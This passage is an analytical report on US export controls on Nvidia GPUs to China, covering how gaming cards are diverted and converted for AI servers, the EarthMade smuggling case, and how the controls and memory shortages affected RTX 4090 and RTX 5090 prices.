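BIS measures China's share by total processing performance (TPP), but it compares only identical chips, so the condition in effect limits the number of chips Nvidia can export. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to customers in the United States, it could export up to 500,000 under the licences. The limit grows only as American customers buy more of the same chip, and many of them have moved on to newer ones. If Nvidia kept an old model in production just for China, it would therefore eventually reach the limit.

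The conditions do little for gamers. The delay condition covers only the product being exported to China, so for an H200 licence it protects buyers of H200s. The factory capacity condition might cover other chips. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) describes it as protecting chips made on a "similar-node or more-advanced" process, or one of about the same generation or newer. The RTX 5090's chip seems to fit. On this reading, Nvidia could not take capacity from RTX 5090s for American gamers to make H200s for China, but it could take capacity from cards for gamers in Germany.

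None of the conditions requires Nvidia to make gaming cards with the capacity that China does not use. Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of the government's 25% tariff on to its Chinese customers, which makes China a less attractive market. Nvidia earns more from an H200 sold at the same price elsewhere without passing through the United States, but the buyer would again be a data centre.

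### Used server chips at home

Hobbyists buy old server chips, mostly to run AI models at home. Two popular ones are Nvidia's Tesla P40, a 2016 card with 24 GB of memory, and the V100 from 2017. Buyers put up with noisy fans and awkward adapters because they get a lot of memory for the money. But the export controls don't cover either chip. The P40's TPP is about 380. The V100's is about 2,000, and its performance density of about 2.5 keeps it below the data-centre limits too.

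There is little evidence that consumers buy restricted server chips. Online auction sites list used A100s and H100s, and a few enthusiasts have written about running them at home. There seem to be no published figures on the number of private buyers, and there is no documented case of a gamer or hobbyist buying an H20 that Nvidia had made for China.

Price is probably the main reason few hobbyists own an H100. Data centre owners can still rent out H100s by the hour, so they have little reason to sell them cheaply. A hobbyist who buys the module version also needs a suitable server board and a way to remove up to 700 watts of heat. Prices will fall as cloud companies replace their H100s, and more of them may then end up in homes.

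Selling old server chips to consumers would not necessarily keep them out of China. Shipping a used H100 there still requires a licence, but a reseller can buy one at auction as easily as a hobbyist can, and nobody routinely tracks such sales. Smugglers could therefore buy chips on the consumer market.

### A hypothetical with 100 gaming cards

Suppose a factory makes 100 cards like the RTX 5090 each month. Before the controls, 20 go to China and 80 to gamers in other countries. The controls then close the Chinese market, and the factory goes on making enough chips for 100 cards. These numbers are invented, and the calculation needs three more assumptions:

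- An H100-equivalent is the compute of one H100, measured by dense 8-bit operations per second. An RTX 5090 is worth about 0.42 of one, so 20 cards are worth about 8.5. The measure ignores memory and links between GPUs.
- AI developers would have bought all 20 of the Chinese cards. In reality gamers would have bought many of them, so the figures for compute denied are upper limits.
- Shops set prices at the level that sells every card, and a 1% price cut brings in about 2% more sales.

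| Where the 20 cards or chips go | Cards for gamers outside China | Price outside China | Compute denied, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, with no controls | 80 | starting price | 0 |
| Gamers in other countries | 100 | about 11% lower | 8.5 |
| Resellers who send them to China | 80 | same as the starting price | 0 |
| Professional cards, sold outside China | 80 | same as the starting price | 8.5 |

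If the 20 cards go to gamers elsewhere, Chinese developers get none, and those gamers have a quarter more cards available. Shops have to cut prices by about 11% to sell them all. People who say the controls help gamers have this outcome in mind. If Nvidia and the shops held prices steady, gamers would benefit from shorter waits instead.

If resellers buy 20 cards abroad and smuggle them into China, gamers have as many cards as they did before the controls. Nvidia still records 100 cards sold outside China, as in the previous case, but China gets as much compute as it would have without the controls. Chinese buyers pay more than before because the resellers want a profit for their trouble and risk. If customs officers seize five of the smuggled cards, nobody gets to use them, and the controls deny China about 2.1 H100-equivalents of compute.

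Resellers might also take more than 20 gaming cards, because Chinese developers who cannot buy H100s have more reason to buy gaming cards and rebuild them for servers. If these developers want 30, gamers elsewhere are left with 70 and the price rises to about 7% above its starting level. China then receives 12.7 H100-equivalents from gaming cards, 50% more than without controls. It may still have less compute overall, because it has lost the H100s.

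If Nvidia puts the 20 chips into professional cards, gamers get the same 80 cards at the same price as before the controls. Engineers, film studios and AI companies outside China get 20 more professional cards. China still loses 8.5 H100-equivalents, as long as the professional cards stay out of the country. If resellers smuggle them in, China gains more than it would from smuggled gaming cards. An RTX PRO 6000 is worth about half an H100 by this measure, so 20 would supply about 10 H100-equivalents, and each has three times as much memory as a gaming card.

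In a real month, the 20 would be split among several uses. Suppose 10 go to gamers, five to professional cards and five to resellers supplying China. Gamers outside China would then have 90 cards at a price about 6% lower, and the controls would deny China about 6.4 H100-equivalents of compute. Each further card that a reseller takes from the gamers' share and sends to China raises the price for the remaining gamers and reduces the compute denied by another 0.42 H100-equivalents.

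## How do gaming cards end up in Chinese AI servers?

Traders buy high-end gaming cards from shops and private sellers, and workshops in China rebuild them to fit AI servers. Reporters have followed this trade since late 2023, first in the RTX 4090 and then in the RTX 5090. Nobody has published a reliable total. The best count comes from one factory manager, who said workers there took apart more than 4,000 cards in December 2023. Larger figures come from guesses based on videos or from simulations of what a determined buyer could obtain. The known buyers are mostly smaller companies, universities and data-centre operators, not China's leading AI laboratories.

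### Stockpiling before the 2023 restriction

BIS gave about a month's notice before it restricted the RTX 4090, so exports to China stayed legal until 17 November 2023. Nvidia reportedly moved a large stock of the cards to China before the deadline, along with the AD102 chips used in them, according to TechPowerUp. China's largest internet companies were probably stockpiling other Nvidia GPUs, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese factories disassemble Nvidia gaming GPUs to make AI accelerators*.

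That November, a user of the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba described visiting a factory where workers were taking RTX 4090s apart. Leaked photographs showed a few pallets of Gainward and Palit cards, and later ones showed cards from Asus, Gigabyte and other brands. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* noted that the factory had reportedly received its cards before the ban. If so, nobody had to smuggle them, but they were still a leak if they went to AI developers. A rule that took effect immediately would have kept some of these cards out.

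The work sped up after the deadline. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that factories and workshops in China were stripping thousands of gaming cards a month, citing two factory managers and two chip buyers, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese companies are repurposing chips for AI*. One manager's factory processed about 1,000 cards in November and more than 4,000 in December, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*. The RTX 4090 was the most popular model.

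Factories had also begun buying the RTX 4090 D to see whether it was worth converting. One manager found a "significant" difference in performance and suggested that the card might not suit training large language models, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Companies Reportedly Disassembling NVIDIA Gaming Cards for AI Development* (2024). That looks too pessimistic, because the card is only about a tenth slower than the RTX 4090 at AI arithmetic and Chinese data centres later bought it.

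### What conversion changes

An RTX 4090 can be used for AI without modification, but its design is poorly suited to servers. Card makers design the cards for roomy desktop cases, and the largest coolers take up four expansion slots. The fans also blow hot air around inside the case, which is a problem when several cards sit side by side.

Converted cards have a blower, a single fan that pushes air along the card and out of one end. A blower card is usually only two slots thick, so a server can hold four or more. The power cable on a retail card often plugs in where a server has no room for it, so converted cards have the connector at the back end.

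To make these changes, the workshop moves the GPU and its memory chips from the gaming board to a new, more compact one. The GPU stays the same, so the card calculates about as fast as before. Tom's Hardware found that the leftover boards and coolers sometimes sold second-hand for less than $50.

Some RTX 4090s needed no conversion because Manli, MSI and AFOX made them with blowers, but these cards became nearly impossible to find in China after the restriction.

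Some workshops also add memory, which matters more for AI than the new cooler. The usual upgrade doubles an RTX 4090 or 4090 D from 24 GB to 48 GB. Chinese data centres have offered 48 GB RTX 4090 Ds for about $2,700 to $5,500 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*.

Adding memory does not raise a card's TPP, so an RTX 4090 D upgraded to 48 GB is still under the limit for gaming cards. But the upgrade changes the card's purpose from gaming to server use, and a server card with the same chip would be restricted. An exporter can therefore legally ship a gaming card to China, and a workshop there can turn it into one the exporter could not legally have shipped. BIS claims authority over transfers within China but has little practical means of policing workshops in Shenzhen.

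Sellers advertise larger memory upgrades for the RTX 5090. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* describes a card with three times the usual memory, listed for less than $4,000, about 65% of the price of an ordinary RTX 5090. That much memory is technically plausible, since the RTX PRO 6000 has the same amount. The price is harder to believe, because a workshop that could sell the unmodified card for more has no obvious reason to add 64 GB of memory and charge less. An online listing is also weak evidence that the seller has working cards to deliver.

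Workshops can also convert older cards. The RTX 3090, released in 2020, has 24 GB of memory and a connector that lets two cards exchange data directly. Nvidia left this connector out of the RTX 4090. The RTX 3090's TPP is about 2,270, less than half the limit for gaming cards, so the 2023 rule does not restrict it. Asus and Gigabyte sold blower versions. There is less evidence of mass conversion for the RTX 3090 than for its successors. Tom's Hardware reported that its price in China rose by 40% around the time of the RTX 4090 ban, which suggests that buyers saw it as a substitute, though some of them were presumably gamers.

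### The same trade in the RTX 5090

The RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025, after the 4,800 limit had been in force for over a year. Sellers could never freely ship it to China, so a large stock of RTX 5090s in a Chinese factory is better evidence of diversion than pallets of RTX 4090s were in November 2023.

TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a video of such a factory, posted in 2025 on Bilibili, a Chinese video site. The video showed machines lifting GPUs and memory chips off gaming boards and soldering them onto new two-slot boards, with more cards waiting on shelves. Khan's *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090 Is Getting Turned Into AI* reports that workers tested the cards before taking them apart and again before packing them. In 2023, reports had described workers taking cards apart by hand. A company that pays for automated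 equipment and a custom board probably expects a steady supply of cards.

Some of the cards on the shelves in the video could have been RTX 5090 Ds, which were then legal in China, and footage of bare boards would not necessarily show the difference. Khan points to the full RTX 5090 because businesses want the AI speed that Nvidia removed from the D. That makes sense, though businesses also bought the slower RTX 4090 D.

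Another video, leaked in October 2026, appears to show a Chinese workshop turning retail RTX 5090s into two-slot blower cards for AI servers, according to Kicevski's *RTX 5090 Cards Are Being Rebuilt for AI Server Racks* (2026). By then Nvidia had reportedly stopped making the card and American shops had almost none left, according to Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026), a summary of a Tom's Hardware story. If that is right, workshops increasingly have to get their cards from existing owners and resellers.

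### What Gamers Nexus found

Factory videos show what happens to cards in China but not how they get there. Gamers Nexus, an American outlet that reviews computer hardware, tried to trace the whole route. Its editor, Steve Burke, and a small crew travelled to Hong Kong, Taiwan and several cities in mainland China, and recorded more than 12 hours of interviews. They released a three-hour documentary on 17 August 2025 and later an article, *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025).

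Burke divided the trade into stages and looked for at least one person at each, as he explained in ChinaTalk's *How GPUs Get Smuggled to China*. The people he found included:

- a Chinese national in the United States who bought restricted cards from private sellers through ordinary second-hand listings and sent the GPUs to Chinese companies, in some cases after stripping them from their boards
- middlemen in China, one of them a man called Vincent who ran a trading company alone
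- the owner of a repair shop that fixed restricted cards and added memory for AI users
- Vinci Chow of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, who used restricted GPUs in his work.

Gaming cards suit this kind of trade because they are ordinary consumer products. An American who sells a used RTX 4090 to a stranger has no duty to ask for an export licence, and usually no reason to suspect that the buyer needs one. The buyer breaks the law by sending the card to China without a licence. Burke thought the man in the United States was almost certainly doing this.

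The cards are traded openly in China, where the law does not forbid buying them. Burke found the middlemen by searching for banned models on Alibaba, the online marketplace. Vincent did not know which cards the United States had restricted, and he was puzzled when Burke told him that the RTX 5090 was one of them, because he could buy it on the market.

Repair shops in China keep graphics cards in use that would otherwise be thrown away. When a card fails, the fault is usually in a cheap part on the board and the GPU still works, so a shop can replace that part or move the GPU to another board. Burke said he knew of no US shop that did the same memory work. A restricted card that reaches China may therefore stay useful longer than its warranty would suggest.

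Some of the cards may never leave China, where factories assemble many of the RTX 5090s that Nvidia's partners sell elsewhere. Burke suspected that some units that fail inspection at these factories are repaired and kept in the country. He had found a data-centre GPU at a university that someone seemed to have built from salvaged parts, but he did not document the practice for gaming cards.

The investigation is good evidence that each stage of the route exists, but much weaker evidence of how many cards take it. Most of the people Burke filmed were small operators. In Taiwan he saw Grace Blackwell systems, large AI servers that staff said were going to China, but he was not allowed to film the servers. Chow would not reveal his suppliers, and the Commerce Department did not reply to questions. Gamers Nexus put the black market at billions of dollars a year, but that figure covers high-end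 AI GPUs in general, and most of the money is probably spent on data-centre GPUs.

Burke also asked nearly everyone whether Nvidia knew. Several answered with the same Chinese saying about keeping one eye open and one eye closed. This is the belief of traders who do not work for Nvidia. The company has dismissed large-scale smuggling as a "non-starter".

### The EarthMade case

Prosecutors have more power than journalists to obtain invoices and shipping records, and a case they brought in 2026 reportedly involves gaming cards. On 1 October, federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. A grand jury had indicted him on three counts: conspiracy to break export-control law, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. The details below are prosecutors' allegations, which they have yet to prove in court.

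Lui and others allegedly bought restricted servers between 2023 and 2024, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork, and had them shipped on to China without licences. EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024 (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government.

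The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) applies the $300 million to "high-end computer servers" containing GPUs commonly used for AI, so the whole sum is not the value of smuggled gaming cards. Some coverage made the case sound like one about gaming cards, including Connor (2026), whose headline, *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA*, names two of them.

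The one transaction with a published price also appears to have involved data-centre GPUs. Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. Eight RTX 4090s cost about $12,800 at their launch price, and the rest of a server would not make up the difference. Eight H100s at $25,000 each come to $200,000, which is much closer to the price per server.

The RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025, after the alleged shipments, so it is very unlikely to have been among them. Prosecutors may have named it in connection with a later order or as an example of a controlled product. The RTX 4090 was on sale throughout the period of the alleged shipments and could have been included. Even 1% of the $300 million would buy about 1,500 of them at $2,000 each. Without a breakdown by product, we can't reliably tell from the case how many gaming cards were shipped.

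### Who buys the cards

Factory managers told the Financial Times that the main customers in late 2023 were small AI laboratories and companies that had not stockpiled enough data-centre GPUs before the October rule. Summarising the report, Tom's Hardware called these companies public enterprises, which in China could suggest state ownership, while TrendForce called them listed companies.

Universities also buy gaming cards, and their purchases leave records. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese procurement documents from July 2025 to January 2026. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for ten RTX 4090s and two A800s, which are restricted data-centre GPUs. The stated purpose was remote control of a container terminal. C4ADS flagged the tender as a concern because the university has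 also supplied a ship-design institute that ultimately belongs to a state-owned defence manufacturer.

Ten RTX 4090s have about 3.3 H100-equivalents of compute, which is enough for a research group but very little for an AI company. C4ADS found only a tender, and the university had not yet awarded the contract. But the tender specifies the gaming card and its intended use, and it shows a Chinese institution openly seeking RTX 4090s about two years after the United States restricted them.

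Data-centre operators have also bought gaming cards, sometimes more than they needed, so a card in a Chinese server rack does not always mean more AI work in China. The operators selling 48 GB RTX 4090 Ds were trying to raise cash because much of their capacity stood idle. According to the report that Tom's Hardware cited, a data centre has to be in use more than 70% of the time to make a profit, and these were in use less than 20% of the time. Tom's Hardware was not sure that anyone had ever used the cards.

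There is little evidence that the best-known Chinese AI companies use gaming cards in their main computing clusters. Those companies can buy Chinese chips and permitted Nvidia ones, and many have rented GPUs abroad. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluded that Chinese users were probably running small or moderate AI workloads on gaming cards. IAPS expected large buyers to become interested mainly if China could not make enough AI chips of its own.

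The controls explain only part of this demand. IAPS calculated that top gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offer three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money. A small laboratory in China might well choose gaming cards even if it could legally buy H100s, as small laboratories elsewhere do. Some converted cards also leave China again, because buyers abroad can order them from Alibaba. A hobbyist in Poland who buys a 48 GB RTX 4090 this way is not a target of the controls, so counting all the cards that Chinese workshops convert would somewhat overstate how many reach the users the controls target.

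### How many cards

The published numbers range from ten to millions because they measure very different things.

| Evidence | Number of gaming cards | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Factory photographs, November 2023 | probably hundreds | rough estimate from a few pallets |
| One factory, December 2023 | more than 4,000 in a month | its manager, speaking to the Financial Times |
| RTX 5090 video, 2025 | "probably" thousands in total | Khan's guess |
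| Leaked RTX 5090 video, October 2026 | thousands a day | press estimate based on the footage |
| Shanghai Maritime University tender | 10 | procurement document |
| IAPS scenarios to 2035 | hundreds of thousands to millions | simulation of what China could acquire |

The factory manager's figure is the most informative because the manager was in a position to know, and it covers a specific place and month. But it is one person's claim, and the manager may have had reasons to make the business look large. If all 4,000 cards were RTX 4090s, together they had about as much compute as 1,300 H100s.

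December 2023 was not a typical month, so the factory's 4,000 cards that month can't be reliably scaled up to 48,000 a year. Factories had just received a rush of stock, and their customers had just lost access to the A800 and H800. The national total for that month was probably higher than 4,000, because this was one factory among several.

The estimate of thousands a day is much weaker. Fox and Lion point out that it rests on leaked footage, and a video of one workshop cannot show how many others there are or how often they run at full speed. Even 2,000 cards a day would be about 60,000 a month, or 15 times as many as the 2023 factory handled. At $8,500 each, the price Fox and Lion give for the cheapest custom models, the cards alone would cost about $500 million a month. Workshops may have reached that rate briefly by buying up the last stock, but they could hardly have sustained it if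 Nvidia had stopped making the card and American shops had nearly run out.

Official records, by contrast, undercount the chips that reach China. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, for $1.7 million. Gaming cards sell for far less than the average of roughly $30,000 per chip, so most of the money must have gone on data-centre GPUs or the equipment around them. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips that the documents named, and it considers its totals almost certainly too low. The undercount is probably larger for gaming cards, because private companies that buy converted cards from workshops do not publish tenders.

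IAPS estimated that Chinese buyers could obtain millions of cards over about ten years with a well-funded effort. A factory that converted 4,000 cards a month would handle 480,000 in ten years. IAPS considered its largest scenario implausible because BIS would probably respond to legal imports on that scale. It also estimated that better policy and enforcement could cut the number of cards obtained to about a third.

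## Have the controls raised the price of gaming cards?

The controls roughly doubled the price of the RTX 4090 in China in late 2023, and they were probably the main cause of a $400 rise in the United States. Their part in the much larger price rises of 2026 is less clear. A worldwide shortage of memory chips has raised the price of many gaming cards, including ones that exporters can freely ship to China, and AI companies everywhere want the RTX 5090. Resellers who buy RTX 5090s for China have probably added to its price, but nobody has counted those cards. The controls have had little visible effect on cheaper cards.

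### How a ban in one country moves prices in others

When exporters can no longer ship a card to China, shops there can sell only the stock they already have. Gamers and AI developers compete for it, and the price rises until enough of them give up. Sellers can raise prices as soon as they hear that no more cards are coming, even if they still have plenty in stock.

Traders then look for cards in other countries. Suppose a card costs $1,600 in Los Angeles and $3,500 in Shenzhen. A trader who spends $500 smuggling it to Shenzhen makes $1,400. As more traders do this, the price rises in Los Angeles and falls in Shenzhen, until the gap is about equal to the cost and risk of smuggling.

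The manufacturer also sends cards meant for China to shops elsewhere, so gamers outside China pay more only if resellers take more cards away from those shops than the manufacturer adds.

Some of these effects should fade sooner than others. A rush to stockpile ends when legal shipments stop, and shops elsewhere can restock over the next few months. Chinese gamers can find cards more easily once a manufacturer offers a similar one it can legally sell them. But Chinese AI developers may pay extra for restricted cards for years if they can't get enough data-centre GPUs. In *RTX 4090s reportedly being stockpiled as China ban looms*, Laird expected any rush by gamers to pass quickly, but thought prices could stay high "indefinitely" if Chinese buyers used the RTX 4090 in place of the H100.

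### The RTX 4090 in late 2023

The RTX 4090 launched in China at 12,999 yuan in October 2022. BIS announced the restriction on 17 October 2023, and two days later the card cost about 26,000 yuan, according to TweakTown (2023). Bloomberg (2023) found prices of up to 29,000 yuan, or about $4,000, on the shopping site Taobao. JW Insights reported that most of the remaining cards on JD.com, another large shopping site, cost over 20,000 yuan and some nearly 50,000. These were asking prices, and few buyers may have paid the highest ones.

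Exporters could legally ship the card for another four weeks, so the first price jump reflected sellers' expectations rather than a shortage. Some merchants told reporters that stocking up was a gamble because the price could fall if the United States lifted the restriction.

American prices rose more slowly. Before the announcement, buyers could easily find the card at its list price of $1,599, according to Laird. Later in October, the cheapest one at Newegg, an American online retailer, was $1,699, according to PC Gamer's *RTX 4090 prices in US tick upwards as China ban approaches*. When the restriction took effect on 17 November, Newegg had one model at $1,899 and the next cheapest at $1,999, according to Tom's Hardware's *You know what's NOT a Black Friday deal?*. By the Black Friday sales a week later, shoppers could not find a new one for under $2,000. Used cards cost about $1,750,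 more than the list price of a new one, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 GPU Prices Hit Close To $2000* (2023).

A trader who bought a card for $2,000 and sold it for 29,000 yuan would have nearly doubled their money before costs. Photographs posted online showed Vietnamese traders with piles of RTX 4090s that were supposedly going to China, though Laird could not confirm this.

### What the RTX 4080 comparison suggests

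The RTX 4080 is a useful comparison because it is from the same generation as the RTX 4090 and Nvidia could still sell it in China. Digital Trends' *This might be why the RTX 4090 is getting so expensive* reports that the RTX 4080 commonly sold below its list price that November, and that the RTX 4090 was the only card whose price was rising. Higher shipping costs, stronger demand from gamers, or some retailers' habit of raising prices just before a sale would probably have affected both cards, so something particular to the RTX 4090 seems to have added at least $400.

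The export restriction may explain the difference in price between the RTX 4090 and the RTX 4080, but so may memory. The RTX 4090 has 24 GB and the RTX 4080 has 16 GB, and AI developers everywhere would have wanted the larger memory even without the controls.

There were also rumours that Nvidia would release an improved RTX 4080 in January but not an improved RTX 4090. Shops may have cut the RTX 4080's price to clear their stock, which would make the comparison overstate the effect of the restriction.

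Tom's Hardware suggested further causes of the price rise. Nvidia might have stopped making the RTX 4090 to prepare for a faster model, and the card's price had already been rising slowly for months. The site also expected that card makers would have to move assembly out of China, which would be a cost of the controls. That cost may have been small, since Chinese factories later assembled many RTX 5090s for other countries.

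AI demand outside China is unlikely to have been the main cause. AI developers had wanted large memories all year, but buyers could still find the card at or near list price until the announcement. Its price then rose by a quarter in less than six weeks. Most of the $400 increase probably came from the restriction, especially the rush to get cards into China before the deadline. If so, by giving a month's notice, BIS raised prices for American gamers as well as letting more cards into China.

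Wccftech expected the RTX 4090's price to start falling by the end of 2023 or early 2024, and Digital Trends also expected the rise to be temporary. Gamers in China could soon buy the RTX 4090 D instead. TechPowerUp reported an expected price of 13,000 yuan for it, almost the same as the RTX 4090's launch price.

### The RTX 5090's rise

The controls have covered the RTX 5090 since it went on sale, so they cannot by themselves explain why its price more than doubled in 2026. Either demand grew, in China or elsewhere, or the cards became scarcer or more expensive to make.

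TechSpot (2026) recorded the lowest price of cards in stock in ten countries in November 2025, April 2026 and July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* gives the prices for 1 September 2026 and for the same models a year earlier. Two weeks later, only third-party sellers were selling the RTX 5090 at the big American online shops, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. The German price for mid-September is from TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026), and the October price is from TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* (2026).

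| Date | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $1,999 | €2,099 |
| September 2025 | $2,250 | €2,249 |
| November 2025 | $2,500 | €2,600 |
| April 2026 | $3,700 | €3,600 |
| July 2026 | $3,980 | €4,000 |
| 1 September 2026 | $4,999 | €4,850 |
| Mid-September 2026 | about $6,400 | over €5,200 |
| 2 October 2026 | usually over $7,000 | |

The last two American prices are not fully comparable with the earlier ones. Ordinary retailers had run out, and some third-party sellers were asking $9,500 or more. Recent customers of one of the cheapest sellers complained that their orders had never arrived. Some of these cards may not have sold at the listed price, or at all.

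### What the memory shortage explains

AI data centres have ordered so much memory that manufacturers cannot supply everyone. DDR5, the main memory in ordinary PCs, more than quadrupled in price in the eight months to July 2026, according to TechSpot. Gaming card prices rose much less, to an average of 16% above launch, or 10% without the RTX 5090. Memory is only part of the cost of a card, and shops were still selling cards they had bought months earlier. Retailers told TechSpot that they were paying 10 to 15% more for new deliveries of Nvidia's 16 GB cards, and some card makers warned of rises of up to 40%.

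The table shows TechSpot's prices for Nvidia's current cards. For the last column, TechSpot converted each American launch price into local currency and added local taxes.

| Card | Memory | US price, Nov 2025 | US price, July 2026 | Average above launch price, ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 | 8 GB | $290 | $340 | about 0% |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 8 GB | $340 | $360 | slightly below launch price |
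| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $400 | $570 | 22% |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | $480 | $600 | 6% |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | $730 | $960 | about 20% |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $980 | $1,250 | 18% |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $2,500 | $3,980 | 94% |

Cards with more memory rose more in price, whether or not they were expensive to begin with. The 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti is one of Nvidia's cheaper cards, but it was further above its launch price than the RTX 5080 was.

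The two versions of the RTX 5060 Ti differ mainly in memory size, so their prices also give a rough estimate of what memory adds to a card's price. In the United States, the 16 GB version cost $60 more than the 8 GB version in November and $210 more in July. The price of the extra 8 GB therefore rose by $150, or about $19 per gigabyte. At that rate, the RTX 5090's 32 GB would have added about $600 to the card's price. Its price rose by $1,480, so memory would explain about 40% of the increase. The same calculation with German prices gives about 30%.

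This estimate may be too high. AMD also sells the RX 9060 XT in 8 GB and 16 GB versions, and the American price gap between them grew by only $15. At that rate, 32 GB would account for an increase of about $60, though AMD's card uses an older type of memory. But the RTX 5080 has half as much memory as the RTX 5090, and its price rose by $270, which fits the higher estimate.

Memory costs do not seem to explain most of the RTX 5090's price rise after July either. If the RTX 5080's price had risen by the full 40% that some card makers warned of, it would have cost $500 more. Doubling that to account for the RTX 5090's larger memory gives $1,000, about a third of its price increase between July and October.

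### Scarce cards and AI buyers

The memory shortage also affects how many cards Nvidia makes. The company has reportedly been allocating memory to the products that earn the most per gigabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026). At launch prices, the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti cost about $27 per gigabyte, the 8 GB version $48 and the RTX 5090 $62. The professional RTX PRO 6000 sold for more than $80 per gigabyte. These are shop prices, not Nvidia's profits, but they suggest why the company would favour professional cards when memory is short.

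In February 2026 Jensen Huang said that supplies for gaming would be "very tight" for a couple of quarters, Tom's Hardware reported. Analysts thought Nvidia might not launch a new gaming GPU that year, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By October, one laptop maker described an "extremely limited supply" of the RTX 5090, according to TechRadar's *Can Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU get even more expensive?*. Reports suggested that Nvidia was ending production, which would help explain why ordinary retailers ran out so suddenly in September.

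AI buyers compete with gamers for the cards that remain. A company that earns money from a card can pay more for it than most gamers would, and TechSpot considered the RTX 5090 at $4,000 more of a workstation card for AI than a gaming GPU. AI buyers could get 32 GB of memory for less, since Nvidia's professional RTX Pro 4500 cost about $3,100 in July. But its chip is closer to the RTX 5080's than the 5090's, so buyers who also wanted speed had reason to pay more for the 5090.

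Nvidia's accounts do little to separate these causes. Its gaming revenue rose from $11.4 billion to $16.0 billion in the year to January 2026. Between the third and fourth quarters it fell 13%, to $3.7 billion, and Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* attributes the fall to shops having enough stock after the holidays.

Nvidia then stopped reporting gaming separately and put it in a category called Edge Computing, with workstations, cars and robotics. Gaming had made up almost two-thirds of the products in that category. Nvidia reported Edge Computing revenue of $5.8 billion for the quarter to January and $6.4 billion for the quarter to April. Blackwood (2026) calculates in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that it reached about $8.2 billion in the quarter to October.

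PC Gamer's *Nvidia says it would be making a whole lot more money* noted in August that Nvidia credited workstation sales for this growth. Revenue can also rise because each card costs more, so the growth does not show that gamers bought more cards.

### Tariffs and cards bought for export

American tariffs probably had little to do with the RTX 5090's rise. A US import tariff would mainly affect American prices, but between November 2025 and July 2026 the card's price rose by 59% in the United States, 54% in Germany and 55% in Britain. Tariffs may have mattered more for cheaper cards, since the RTX 5060 was 13% above its launch price in the United States and close to it in most other countries. But TechSpot found that, excluding the RTX 5090, Canadians were paying the most relative to launch prices, and a US tariff would not obviously explain that.

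The table divides up the American rise of $1,480 between November and July.

| Cause | Possible part of the rise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory costs | $60 to $600 | price gaps between 8 GB and 16 GB cards |
| US tariffs | probably very little | similar rises in other countries |
| AI demand outside China, reduced supply and cards bought for export, together | roughly $880 to $1,420 | what remains |

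Exports could account for part of the last row, but probably not all of it. If a 1% change in price changes sales by about 2%, as in the earlier example with 100 cards, resellers would have had to take nearly 40% of the RTX 5090s outside China to cause the remaining $880 by themselves, even if memory accounts for $600. Nvidia does not publish sales of the card. But if it brought in a tenth of the company's gaming revenue at $1,500 each, 40% would be about 35,000 cards a month, almost nine times as many as the Chinese factory manager reported for December 2023.

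The timing of the price increases is also hard to interpret. China began turning away the RTX 5090 D V2 in May 2026, which gave buyers there more reason to seek the full RTX 5090. From April to July, the RTX 5090's price rose by 12% on average across TechSpot's ten countries, while prices of other cards hardly changed. More Chinese buying could explain this, but so could a cut in production. In the United States, $1,200 of the $1,480 increase had already happened by April.

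A large gap between Chinese and foreign prices would be better evidence of buying for export. In late 2023 the RTX 4090 cost about twice as much in China as in the United States. TechSpot's figures cover ten countries but not China, so they cannot show whether there was a similar gap in 2026.

The controls raise gaming card prices outside China only through the extra cards that Chinese developers buy because they can't get enough data-centre GPUs. Even an exact count of exported cards would not isolate this effect, because Chinese buyers would compete for RTX 5090s without the controls too.

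### Who paid

In 2023 the controls cost Chinese buyers of the RTX 4090 the most. Americans who bought the same card that November paid about a quarter more than its list price. People who already owned one gained, at least on paper, because they could sell it used for more than it had cost new.

In 2026 the RTX 5090 became more expensive in all ten countries that TechSpot tracked. Between November and July its price rose by 89% in Poland, 71% in India and 22% in Brazil, and most of the other increases were near the average of 55%. The controls may have caused some of the rise.

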